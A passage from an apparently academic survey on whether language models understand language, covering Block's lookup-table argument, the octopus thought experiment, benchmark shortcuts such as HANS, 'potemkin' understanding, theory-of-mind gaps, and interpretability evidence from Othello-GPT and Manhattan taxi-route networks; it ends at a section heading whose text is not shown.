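Block's imagined machine can respond sensibly to anything, but he says it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers did all the thinking. He concludes that being able to respond sensibly isn't enough for intelligence, and that how a system produces its answers also matters.

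One objection is that Block has merely given "intelligent" a new meaning. He answers with the example of Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones seems to be a genius until people learn his method, and then they change their minds about him without changing what they mean by "intelligent".

The more serious objection is the size of the list. Block starts from an old estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), Drew McDermott allows the judge up to 500 characters per turn, made up mostly of common words. Covering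 every possible message at just one point in the conversation would take about 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ entries. The observable universe has a volume of only about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths, a unit vastly smaller than an atom.

Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence. His reply works against a definition of intelligence as the capacity to converse, but not against the weaker claim that an hour of good conversation is strong evidence of intelligence in the actual world, where nobody could build the full table. Block also suggests that a smaller table combined with some tricks might do as well as most people. McDermott answers that nobody has proposed a realistic way to shrink the table that much without serious research on language and knowledge, and that a program built on such research would no longer be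 trivial.

The kind of lookup table Block described would be too large to build for open-ended conversation, so good answers to a long series of unpredictable questions can rule it out. A table for a fixed benchmark can be small. One with an entry for each GSM8K test question would match every label and fit easily on a phone, so a high score on published questions cannot by itself rule out lookup.

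McDermott also challenges the claim that the table would be unintelligent. Someone might produce it automatically from a working computational model of a mind, as an "optimized" version that gives the same responses. If the original model had mental states, he argues, the table should have them too. He admits that almost everyone who hears Block's argument accepts its conclusion, and the example of Jones helps explain why. But this part of the argument, unlike the arithmetic, rests on intuition.

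### Bender and Koller's octopus

Searle and Block assume a machine that answers perfectly and ask whether its answers would be enough to show understanding. Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on text would eventually give bad answers.

Bender and Koller define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between a form and the speaker's communicative intent, which concerns something outside language. Understanding, for them, is getting from the words to the intent. A program trained only to predict text receives only form. They argue that form alone doesn't carry enough information to learn how words relate to intents, and conclude that such a program cannot learn meaning.

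"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict one speaker's replies from statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and takes that speaker's place. It handles small talk well, and when the remaining islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it gets by with "Cool idea, great job!" But when a bear attacks and the islander asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't offer useful help because it cannot connect the words to sticks or bears.

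Bender and Koller gave a similar plea for help to GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots can give sensible advice in the same situation. This counts against the prediction that systems without access to the world will fail when the conversation turns to practical matters. But it is an imperfect test, because the argument covers only systems trained purely to predict text, and developers now also train models on people's ratings of their answers and often on images.

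The best reply challenges the premise about information. People wrote the training text, and many of them had seen and handled the things they wrote about. On causal theories of reference, a person can refer to Napoleon without having met him because they belong to a community whose use of the name goes back to him. According to Chen and colleagues, some philosophers argue that language models refer to Napoleon and to strawberries in the same way, through the people who wrote the text. Critics respond that a proper connection requires senses or communicative intentions, which they think the models lack.

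If the reply succeeds, the octopus's word "coconut" refers to coconuts, but the octopus still couldn't pick one out from a pile of mangoes. Someone who thinks understanding a word requires recognising what it refers to will remain unconvinced that the octopus understands "coconut". Others will point out that people talk competently about many things they couldn't recognise.

### The two camps

*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes a research community split into two camps. It cites a survey from that year in which 51% of 480 language-processing researchers agreed that some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense", and 49% disagreed. The question was about what is possible in principle, so the result doesn't show how many of them thought the models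 of 2022 already understood anything.

People who credit models with understanding cited the quality of the models' text and their results on benchmarks, where Google's PaLM often equalled or beat human scores. Some also held that meaning comes from conceptual role, or how a concept relates to other concepts, which a model could learn from text alone. Opponents argued that models have no experience of the world, so a model can use the word "tickle" without ever having felt one, and that fluent text easily fools people.

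Mitchell and Krakauer do not fully side with either camp, but they doubt that benchmarks can settle the question. BERT, an early Google model, came close to human performance on a test of understanding arguments. Other researchers then found that words such as "not" helped predict the correct option, and when they removed these clues, BERT's score fell to roughly the level of guessing. Mitchell and Krakauer think that human understanding rests on compact mental models of causes, which let people generalise from little data. They also accept that very large statistical systems might have a different, nonhuman form of understanding.

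Mitchell and Krakauer's statement that the best models lacked these human abilities is four years old and no longer a good guide. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) point out that models performed at gold-medal level in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Mitchell and Krakauer's warning about tests has held up better. A test that works for people relies on assumptions about how people arrive at answers, and those assumptions can fail for a model, however capable it is.

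Keller and Eisenmann argue that it is premature to rule out understanding in language models, and they attribute the sceptical view to two misconceptions. One is that a simple training goal, such as predicting the next word, can produce only simple processing. They respond by comparing training with evolution, in which the basic goals of surviving and reproducing led to complicated ones such as forming social bonds. The other is that an ability is either fully present or absent, so that any failure proves its absence. As an example of the sceptical view, they quote David Leslie, who wrote in 2023 that these models "stitch together vectorized symbol strings" according to how likely the strings are to occur together.

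The comparison with evolution removes one bad argument against machine understanding but doesn't provide an argument for it. The point that understanding comes in degrees is a good answer to people who infer too much from a single failure, but it would not persuade Searle. He readily accepted that point and described his own understanding of German as partial, but wrote that the computer's understanding "is zero".

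Freeborn argues that deep learning systems often do understand things on his model-based account, but that their understanding is "fractured" compared with the scientific ideal. Their internal symbols don't correspond to the parts of the thing they model, they don't explicitly reduce it to more basic principles, and they do little to unify what they represent.

### Disagreeing about facts and disagreeing about words

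McDermott's suggestion of renaming UNDERSTAND as G0034 can help here too. If people describe what a system does, how it works and where it came from without using the word "understand", some of their disagreements disappear. The two scientists would have nothing left to argue about, because they agree on the table, the formula and both scores, and differ only over what to call understanding.

Bender and Koller would still disagree with many of their critics, because they make a prediction about what systems trained only on text can do. Researchers could test this prediction by training a model on only text and giving it new practical problems. Searle's dispute with defenders of the systems reply is harder to classify. Both sides expect the same answers from the Chinese room and agree on how it works. But Searle thinks there is a further fact about whether anything in the room knows what the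 symbols are about, and no test of the answers could establish it. A critic who thinks there is no such fact will regard the rest of the dispute as verbal.

Chalmers observes in *Verbal Disputes* that questions about what counts as "marriage" or "murder" may be partly about words, yet the answers can seriously affect people's lives. Chen and colleagues raise a similar problem about an AI therapist. Whether it is acceptable might depend on whether it understands its patients, and a regulator who looks only at test results could reach a different decision from one who thinks that understanding grief requires having felt it. The two would need to agree on what patients need from the system before more testing could settle their disagreement.

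The table sets out how much good test answers can establish on each account.

| Account | Test behaviour as evidence of understanding | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | It is sufficient if the tests cover the full range of the ability. A single benchmark is partial evidence. | New and varied questions that nobody could have prepared for. |
| Model-based | It is partial evidence, because different internal processes can give the same answers. | Evidence that an internal representation exists and produces the answers. |
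| Explanatory | It is partial evidence, and weak if the questions ask only for facts. | Unfamiliar questions about what would happen if something changed. |
| Connection to the world | It is no evidence of the connection where systems with different histories would answer alike. It is partial evidence if, as Bender and Koller predict, systems without the connection eventually fail. | Information about the training data and the system's contact with the world. |
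| Consciousness or intentionality | For Searle, it is no evidence once a program is known to account for the behaviour. | A theory of which physical systems have these properties. |

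## Understanding inferred from test answers

Test scores are stronger evidence of understanding under the ability account than under other accounts. Several well-known benchmarks have had "understanding" or "comprehension" in their names or publicity.

SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, consists of questions about passages from Wikipedia. In January 2018, Microsoft and Alibaba announced that their systems had beaten the estimated human score. Microsoft's system matched the reference answer exactly on 82.65% of the questions and Alibaba's on 82.44%, compared with 82.30% for people.

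An Associated Press article, *AI can read! Tech firms race to smarten up thinking machines* (2018), describes an easy question that Microsoft's system got wrong. Asked which Carolina Panthers player made the most interceptions in the 2015 season, the system answered Josh Norman instead of Kurt Coleman, although the right answer only required noticing that seven is more than four. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote that computers were still a long way from comprehending general text as people do.

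Michael Littman, a computer scientist quoted in the article, objected to comparing machines with people on SQuAD. He thought a machine could equal people but not beat them, because people decide which answers are correct. The human score of 82% also partly reflects exact-match scoring, under which someone who answers "in 1969" can lose the point if the label is "1969".

Six months before the announcements, *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017) had tested sixteen published models on passages with distracting sentences added. Their average score fell from 75% to 36%, on a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping words. A careful reader might stumble over a few of these sentences, but such a large drop suggests that the models often picked out text that merely resembled an answer. The study predates the Microsoft and Alibaba systems, so it is only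 indirect evidence about them.

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) introduced the General Language Understanding Evaluation (*GLUE*), which combines nine existing tasks into one score. They wanted models whose understanding went beyond "the detection of superficial correspondences between inputs and outputs". Because they knew that models might use shortcuts, they also wrote 1,100 test items by hand, using pairs of very similar sentences so that surface clues would be of little help. But they offered these items as a tool for analysing errors and left them out of the main score.

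Top models beat the human score on GLUE within a year of its release, and models reached roughly human level on its harder successor, SuperGLUE, in about a year. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, concluded that these benchmarks must be missing important facets of language understanding. This inference is reasonable only if other evidence shows that the models fall short, because otherwise people could dismiss any test as soon as a machine passed it.

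Hendrycks and colleagues introduced MMLU, a benchmark of 15,908 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 answered 43.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% expected from random guessing. Paid online workers without special training scored 34.5%, and the researchers estimated that experts would score about 89.8%. GPT-3 was already better than humans if judged against the untrained workers, the kind of comparison behind many earlier headlines. Hendrycks and colleagues instead compared it with experts and stressed how much it still needed to improve.

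### The word-overlap shortcut

In MNLI, one of GLUE's nine tasks, a model must decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge".

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) point out that a model could get this example right without working out who paid whom, by answering "entails" whenever all the words of the second sentence also appear in the first. That rule gives the wrong answer for "The actor was paid by the judge" and "The actor paid the judge".

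MNLI's training data did little to steer models away from the shortcut. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 training pairs that support it and 261 that contradict it, so it is right for about 89% of the pairs it applies to. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the first sentence contains a negation that the second lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could get these right with a second shortcut, answering "contradicts" whenever a negation disappears. Together, the two shortcuts could give the right answer for up to 95% of the pairs.

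To find out whether models used the shortcut, McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS. It covers word overlap and two narrower versions of the rule, one of which is that a sentence entails any unbroken string of words inside it. They generated 30,000 sentence pairs from templates, and the shortcut gives the right answer for half of them. They used only nouns and verbs that made sense together in either order, and they checked that the verbs were common enough in MNLI for the models to have learned how they work.

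The researchers trained four models on MNLI, including Google's BERT, and all four scored well on MNLI's own test. On HANS, they were almost always right when the shortcut worked. When it failed, they were right less than 10% of the time in most cases, well below the 50% expected from guessing. If the HANS sentences had merely been confusing, the models should have done badly on both halves. The gap between the halves would be expected if they relied on the shortcut.

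BERT did somewhat better than the other models on some types of sentence pair. It was right 39% of the time on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but never when the subject and object swapped places, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

BERT had done well on another researcher's test that requires telling a subject from an object, so it probably had this information and had learned not to rely on it for MNLI. When McCoy and colleagues added sentences like those in HANS to the training data, the failures became less severe. The low score is therefore good evidence about how these four trained models reached their answers, but much weaker evidence about what models of the same design could learn.

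All four are old, and unlike today's chatbots, they were built for a single labelled task, so HANS scores from 2019 don't show that current models ignore word order. Many of the benchmarks have also stopped being informative. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025), whose subtitle refers to "an era of saturation", tracks successive Claude, Gemini and GPT models. The method behind HANS is still useful, because anyone who suspects a particular shortcut can write questions on which the shortcut and the ability lead to different answers.

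### Keystones and potemkins

Hendrycks and colleagues also noticed a problem that word overlap doesn't explain. GPT-3 could recite the order of operations, with parentheses first, but it completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3, the result of ignoring the parentheses. They suggested that GPT-3 picked up facts more easily than procedures.

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues developed a theory of such gaps and measured them in later models. In their opening example, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write a rhyme, and then correctly judged that its words didn't rhyme. The researchers claim that no human would give this combination of answers. They named the phenomenon after Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them.

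Their theory starts from the fact that an exam can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a concept. They argue that exams still work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. A student who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to reveal the mistake.

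Let X be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples of a haiku. An interpretation is a function f that labels each string as valid (1) or invalid (0). One interpretation, f*, is correct. F_h is the set of interpretations that people might have, and F_l is the set that language models might have.

A keystone set S is a minimal set of strings such that any human interpretation of the concept (any member of F_h) that agrees with the correct interpretation f* on every string in S is f*. So no person who misunderstands the concept would get all of S right. A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation agrees with f* on all of S but not on every other string. Each string on which it differs from f* is a potemkin.

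Suppose people misunderstand haikus in only two ways. Some think the pattern is 5-8-5, and others think any three-line poem is a haiku. The table shows how these people and two invented models would classify four poems.

| Interpretation | 5-7-5 poem about rain | 5-7-5 poem about a train | 5-8-5 poem | Four-line poem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Person who expects 5-8-5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
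| Person who accepts any three lines | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Model P, which rejects poems about trains | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model Q, which accepts any poem | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The 5-8-5 poem is a keystone set on its own, because both kinds of confused person accept it and anyone who understands haikus rejects it. Model P passes the test by rejecting the poem, but its rejection of a valid haiku about a train is a potemkin.

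Mancoridis and colleagues prove that keystones are a valid test for models if F_l = F_h, meaning that models and people can have exactly the same interpretations. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the test is valid whenever every wrong interpretation in F_l fails at least one keystone question. Suppose a model's only possible mistaken interpretation were Q's. No person in the example shares it, so F_l and F_h would differ, but the test would still work because Q wrongly accepts the 5-8-5 poem.

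The paper's formal result is correct, but its abstract makes the stronger claim that benchmarks "are only valid tests if" models' misunderstandings mirror human ones. Mistakes unlike human ones invalidate an exam only if they come from models that passed it, and the researchers look for such mistakes in their experiment.

Another problem is that the theory doesn't allow for slips. Someone who knows exactly what a haiku is might once count "fire" as two syllables and reject a valid haiku. Under the formal definition, that person's interpretation is no longer f*, so they don't understand haikus. People usually distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. The functions describe only answers, so a potemkin could be either a misunderstanding or a lapse.

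### How often models failed to use what they could define

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They treated a correct definition as the keystone, and judged 94.2% of the models' definitions correct.

The models then had to use each concept in three ways. They classified examples, such as deciding whether two words form a slant rhyme. They generated examples that met extra conditions, such as including dialogue and the word "gravity". They edited examples, such as filling the gap in an incomplete haiku. The researchers counted only cases where the model had defined the concept correctly, and reported overall potemkin rates of 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing.

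The first figure means that the models misclassified about 27.5% of the examples, not 55%, because the researchers doubled the error rate on questions where guessing would be right half the time. They didn't double the other two figures, so 0.40 means that 40% of the responses were wrong.

Suppose a model answers a share k of the yes-or-no questions correctly without guessing and picks at random on the rest. On average, it will get (1 − k)/2 of all the questions wrong, so doubling its error rate gives 1 − k, the share on which it guessed. But this calculation assumes that all errors come from guessing. A model that applies a mistaken rule instead of guessing can be wrong more than half the time, and doubling its error rate would then give an impossible guessing rate of more than 100%.

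Results also varied widely between subjects. DeepSeek-R1 misclassified 9% of the examples from game theory but 41% of those involving psychological biases. The bias examples were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and three psychologists labelled them by majority vote. Whether the writer of a post shows "naive cynicism" is partly a matter of opinion, so some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements.

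The pattern reversed on generation tasks. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash failed all of those on game theory but only 18% of those on psychological biases. Some of the game-theory prompts required a three-by-three table of payoffs, all different, with an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes (outcomes where nobody can gain without someone else losing). A person could understand Pareto optimality and still need several attempts to construct such a table.

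Each model wrote only one example per concept, so Gemini's 100% failure rate in game theory is based on at most nine responses. The paper gives it a standard error of zero, which makes it look much more certain than it is. Even nine failures in nine attempts are compatible with a long-run failure rate of about two-thirds. The pooled rates are more reliable, and small samples can't explain a failure rate as high as 40%.

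### Models that disagree with themselves

A model might fail because it has a stable but mistaken idea of a concept, or because it applies different ideas on different occasions. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models for five examples and five non-examples of each of the 32 concepts. In a separate conversation, they showed each model its own answers and asked whether each one was an example of the concept.

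They call the rate of disagreement "incoherence", although it only measures whether what a model writes matches how it later classifies it. A model that always thought haikus had 5-8-5 syllables could get a perfect score. The rates are again doubled, so the average of 0.22 means the models disagreed with themselves 11% of the time. GPT-4o did so 32% of the time, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini only 1.5%.

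The researchers conclude that models contain conflicting representations of the same idea. That could plausibly explain GPT-4o's results, but so could slips in writing that the model later detects, as a person does when proofreading. o3-mini's results showed hardly any conflict.

But o3-mini did badly on another test from the same paper. The researchers gave each model questions from MMLU. When a model answered correctly, they had it write and answer five related questions, then produce a version of each answer with a subtle error. The model then graded the answers, and the researchers counted a potemkin whenever it rejected an answer that was meant to be right or accepted one that was meant to be wrong.

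| Measure | Reported average | Share of responses that failed | o3-mini, reported | o3-mini, share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples | 0.55 | 27.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Generating examples | 0.40 | 40% | not tested | not tested |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 40% | not tested | not tested |
| Self-disagreement | 0.22 | 11% | 0.03 | 1.5% |
| Automated potemkin test | 0.62 | 31% | 0.66 | 33% |

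The two results for o3-mini are compatible because the tasks differ in difficulty. Recognising one's own example of a slant rhyme is fairly easy, while finding an error that a model has deliberately made subtle can be hard even for someone who knows the subject.

Mancoridis and colleagues describe the automated rate as a lower bound on the true potemkin rate. They reason that if a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grading shows a misunderstanding, and that the method misses cases where the model wrongly accepts a bad answer. That argument works for answers that were meant to be right, but not for those with planted errors. If a model tries to introduce an error but leaves the answer correct, and then rightly grades it as correct, the method still counts a potemkin. The model's failure to write a wrong answer is weak evidence about whether it understands the concept.

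The automated evaluation gave Meta's Llama 3.3 a supposed lower bound of 0.82 for how often it misapplies concepts, but its rates on the three direct tests were 0.57, 0.43 and 0.36. The questions were different, so these results don't contradict each other, but 0.82 clearly can't be a minimum for Llama in general.

### Whether people would do better

The claim that these failures are peculiar to machines depends on how people would perform on the same tasks, which Mancoridis and colleagues did not test. They write that they "have faith" that anyone who can clearly define a haiku has understood it. Many teachers would disagree, because students memorise definitions for exams and then can't use them. Some people can also use a concept well without being able to define it.

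The researchers partly accept this. They mention that a student who can state the quadratic formula may not understand it until they have applied it a few times. So they ran a further analysis in which a model passed the keystone only if it also classified several examples correctly. This improved later performance only modestly. But they required the model to get ten further questions right, and even a model that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would do that in only about 35% of attempts (0.9¹⁰). A modest improvement on such a strict measure is weak evidence that the larger keystone failed.

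They also respond to the concern that the tasks were too hard by printing mistakes that they think people who understood the concept would not make. Some of these mistakes are striking, and they support the claim that models sometimes fail in ways people don't. But the researchers selected them to make this point, so the examples can't show how often such mistakes occur or how many of the other errors people would also make.

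*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026), a philosophy paper, argues that definitions and explanations are useful tests because they are quick. Checking someone's record over many tasks takes a lot of work, but asking them to explain a principle or handle an unusual case is a quick way to estimate how well they will cope in new situations. On this view, a person's good explanation only has to be a good predictor of wider competence, not a guarantee of understanding. The question about models is whether their explanations predict it as well.

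Answering that question requires comparing models with people who have given equally good definitions. It also requires comparing models that defined a concept correctly with models that didn't, to see how much a correct definition adds. The potemkin study has little data for the second comparison, since only about 13 of its 224 definitions were wrong.

*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models would reject falsified definitions of software terms. All of the models missed the problem in 69 definitions, 62 of which had structural faults, such as a missing part. The lack of a human comparison affects how these results can be interpreted, since the paper acknowledges that people would also find some of these omissions hard to notice. In some cases, a reasoning model filled in the missing part itself and then accepted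 the definition. The model failed to check the definition properly, but it could fill the gap only because it knew what belonged there.

### Identifying a belief and using it

The same gap between knowing something and using it appears in research on theory of mind, the capacity to attribute beliefs, intentions and emotions to others. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) distinguishes explicit theory of mind (recognising what somebody believes) from applied theory of mind (using that knowledge to predict or judge their behaviour).

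SimpleToM, one of the four benchmarks, consists of very short stories in which a character lacks some information. For example, a shopper might put a carton of sour milk in her basket. A model has to say whether the shopper knows the milk is sour, whether she will pay for it or report it, and whether her behaviour is reasonable. Each question has two possible answers.

Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, identified the character's mental state correctly 99.4% of the time, but predicted the character's behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time and judged it correctly 26.2% of the time. The model wasn't guessing on any of the three, although their average, 51.5%, is about what guessing would produce. Scores so far below 50% on two-option questions suggest a systematic error, as with HANS. Saxena and colleagues observed that some wrong predictions followed the facts of the story instead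 of what the character knew. A model making this error would expect the shopper to report the sour milk even after correctly saying that she doesn't know about it.

When the researchers added a reminder of the character's mental state, Llama's accuracy at predicting behaviour rose from 28.9% to 63.2%. The model could almost always supply this information itself, so much of the original failure seems to have come from not using it. Brief extra training on related questions raised accuracy further, to 69.7%, which is still far from reliable when random guessing would get 50%.

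Improving one applied skill could also harm another. When the researchers instead gave Llama related questions with their answers, it predicted behaviour correctly 66.0% of the time, but its accuracy at judging behaviour fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. Saxena and colleagues therefore leave open how much of the gap comes from a missing ability and how much from an ability that the usual prompts don't bring out.

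The gap isn't universal either. On a benchmark about how mental states change over time, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B scored 7.3 percentage points higher on the applied questions than on the explicit ones. Saxena and colleagues cite psychological research on people with certain clinical profiles who can identify what others believe but have trouble using those beliefs to predict what the others will do. This counts against the idea that only machines can know something in one form and fail to apply it in another, though it doesn't show that any person would make GPT-4o's mistake about rhymes.

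None of these figures describes the leading models of late 2026. The models in the potemkin study date from 2024 and early 2025. Saxena and colleagues tested only models with about 7 to 20 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the gap persists in larger ones. The study of software terms is from 2026 but doesn't repeat the potemkin experiment. A useful repetition would give the same tasks to current models and to people who can define the concepts, with enough examples of each concept to distinguish an occasional slip from a lasting misunderstanding.

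## Understanding inferred from a model's internal workings

Mancoridis and colleagues could use only the models' answers to tell a misunderstanding from a slip. Researchers with a copy of a model can also examine its internal workings. A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple units joined by connections of different strengths, called weights. As the model processes a text, each unit produces a number, called its activation. Researchers can record these numbers, but working out what they represent is much harder. This evidence matters a great deal on model-based accounts of understanding, which require an internal representation that the system uses.

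### Reading activations and changing them

To test whether a network keeps track of some fact about its input, researchers can run the network on many inputs for which they know the fact, record the activations and train a small separate program, called a probe, to predict the fact from them. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold. If the probe is accurate on new inputs, the activations contain the information in a form that a simple calculation can extract.

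Some of the best-known evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a small network that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. It almost always produced legal moves. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes two attempts to read the board from the network's activations. Linear probes trained to detect black and white discs made many errors. A second team trained linear probes to detect "my" discs and "your" discs, from the point of view of the player about to move, and these read the whole board almost perfectly. A probe may therefore fail only because the researcher looked for the wrong thing.

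Successfully reading information from a model's activations is also ambiguous evidence, because activations can contain information that no later step uses. Some of the information is present even before training. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) used a linear readout to recover the positions of street intersections from a network trained on Manhattan taxi rides. The readout accounted for 99% of the variation in latitude and longitude. In an untrained network with random weights, the same method still accounted for 53% of the variation in latitude and 47% in longitude.

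To find out whether a network uses the information in its activations, researchers change the activations and see what happens to the output. In Othello-GPT, they changed the activations representing a black disc to represent a white one. The network then produced moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. This would not have happened if the rest of the network had ignored the representation. Such interventions supply the kind of causal evidence that Borsboom's account of validity requires. A probe can't supply it because it only reads the activations. Because a large enough change almost anywhere in a network will disturb its output, interventions also need controls, and a common one is an equally large change in a random direction.

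### Beckmann and Queloz's three tiers

Beckmann and Queloz start from the common philosophical view that understanding means grasping how things are connected. They distinguish three tiers of understanding by what a model connects.

Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of the same thing. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activations in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. The pattern reached its highest levels only when the bridge was present. When the researchers raised the pattern to ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it said it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that the tool used to find such patterns sometimes picks up statistical artefacts, which makes the intervention more important here.

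State-of-the-world understanding means connecting concepts into facts and, in some cases, updating those facts as things change. The main evidence for this updating comes from Othello-GPT, since a single move in Othello can flip discs all over the board. But the network seemed to rely less on its representation of the board towards the end of a game, possibly because simpler rules were then good enough.

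A model with principled understanding uses one procedure for many cases instead of handling each case separately. The best example is a network that learned a general method for a kind of addition.

Beckmann and Queloz report that models don't leave cruder methods behind as they reach higher tiers, but run a "motley mix" of mechanisms in parallel. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 used one mechanism that estimated the sum at roughly 92 and others that worked out its last digit, which together gave 95. In tests of formal logic, researchers found a circuit, a group of components that work together, that handled the structure of an argument correctly. But mechanisms that responded to the argument's content sometimes overwhelmed this circuit, and the model was less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises were absurd. A model can therefore contain a sound mechanism and still answer wrongly,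 or may answer correctly without using it.

People use shortcuts too, so a model's mixture of shortcuts and other mechanisms doesn't by itself rule out understanding. Beckmann and Queloz reply that people can override their shortcuts and look for a few principles that explain a lot. But careful scientists do this more than most people usually do.

### The taxi networks

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a network could learn the street map of Manhattan from directions alone. The researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on taxi rides. Each ride consisted of a starting intersection, a destination and a list of turns such as north or south-east. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes calculated with slightly altered street lengths, and a third from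 random wandering.

Nearly every next turn that the networks predicted was legal, and the first network found the true shortest route 97% of the time. But legal moves are weak evidence of a map. Vafa and colleagues show this with a version of Connect Four on a grid 1,000 rows high, where players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that ignored the board and picked columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

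They therefore devised two tests that use longer series of turns. In both, a network accepts a continuation of a route if it gives every turn a probability above 1%. The compression test takes two routes that reach the same intersection, with the same destination still to come. The same continuations are legal after both routes, so a network with a correct map should accept the same ones. The distinction test takes routes that end in different places and finds continuations that are legal after only one of them. It measures how often the network accepts such a continuation where it is legal and rejects it where it is not.

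| Training routes | Legal next turns | Location found by linear probe | Compression | Distinction | Valid routes with detours at 10% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% | 6% |
| Shortest, altered street lengths | about 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% | 4% |
| Random wandering | about 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

To create detours, the researchers replaced some of the network's turns with the legal turn that it ranked lowest. The shortest-route network produced valid routes 99% of the time without detours, but only 66% of the time when detours affected 1% of turns. The wandering network performed far better with detours, and its share of valid routes dropped to 51% only when they affected 75% of turns.

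Vafa and colleagues also drew a map from the wandering network's routes between 6,400 pairs of places. They added false streets only when they could not fit a route onto real ones. The map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. As a control, they put random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors, and the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan. They concluded that the network's model of the city was incoherent.

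That conclusion was about the inside of the network, but the map came entirely from its outputs. When Beckmann and colleagues examined the activations of the same wandering network, they found an accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell with at least 90% accuracy whether the taxi was there. To test whether the network used this information, they took a taxi one move from its destination and changed its encoded position to another intersection, also one move away but in a different direction. In 200 such cases, the network chose the correct move for the new position 93% of the time. It chose that move 8% of the time when they inserted a random intersection instead, and never when they changed nothing.

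The network's errors came from misrepresenting the taxi's location. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns, so if the signal for the true location weakens, the pattern for another intersection can take over. This happened mostly when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such positions made up only 0.1% of positions in ordinary rides but 5.4% when the researchers recreated the map-drawing test, where they accounted for 57% of the rides that ended in an illegal move. These errors aren't scattered at random, which may be why the control map looked so much better.

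The same problem affected the compression test. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which had failed the test, and in every pair the activations placed both taxis at the correct intersection. When the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct location throughout the ride, the compression score rose from 52% to 69%. The increase supports their explanation, although the score was still far from perfect.

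The disagreement is partly about what counts as recovering the map. Vafa and colleagues require a network to accept all the legal routes and no others, and the wandering network fails that standard. It can still have an accurate map that it doesn't follow reliably. The network trained on shortest routes is a better example of good outputs despite a poor internal map. By the same 90% standard, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% of intersections from its activations. The probe in the table scored 91%, but it used a different method, and its score is an average over rides, which gives busy intersections more weight.

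Training also makes a difference. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) used the wandering routes to train a network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. The map drawn from the network's routes was closer to the real one.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

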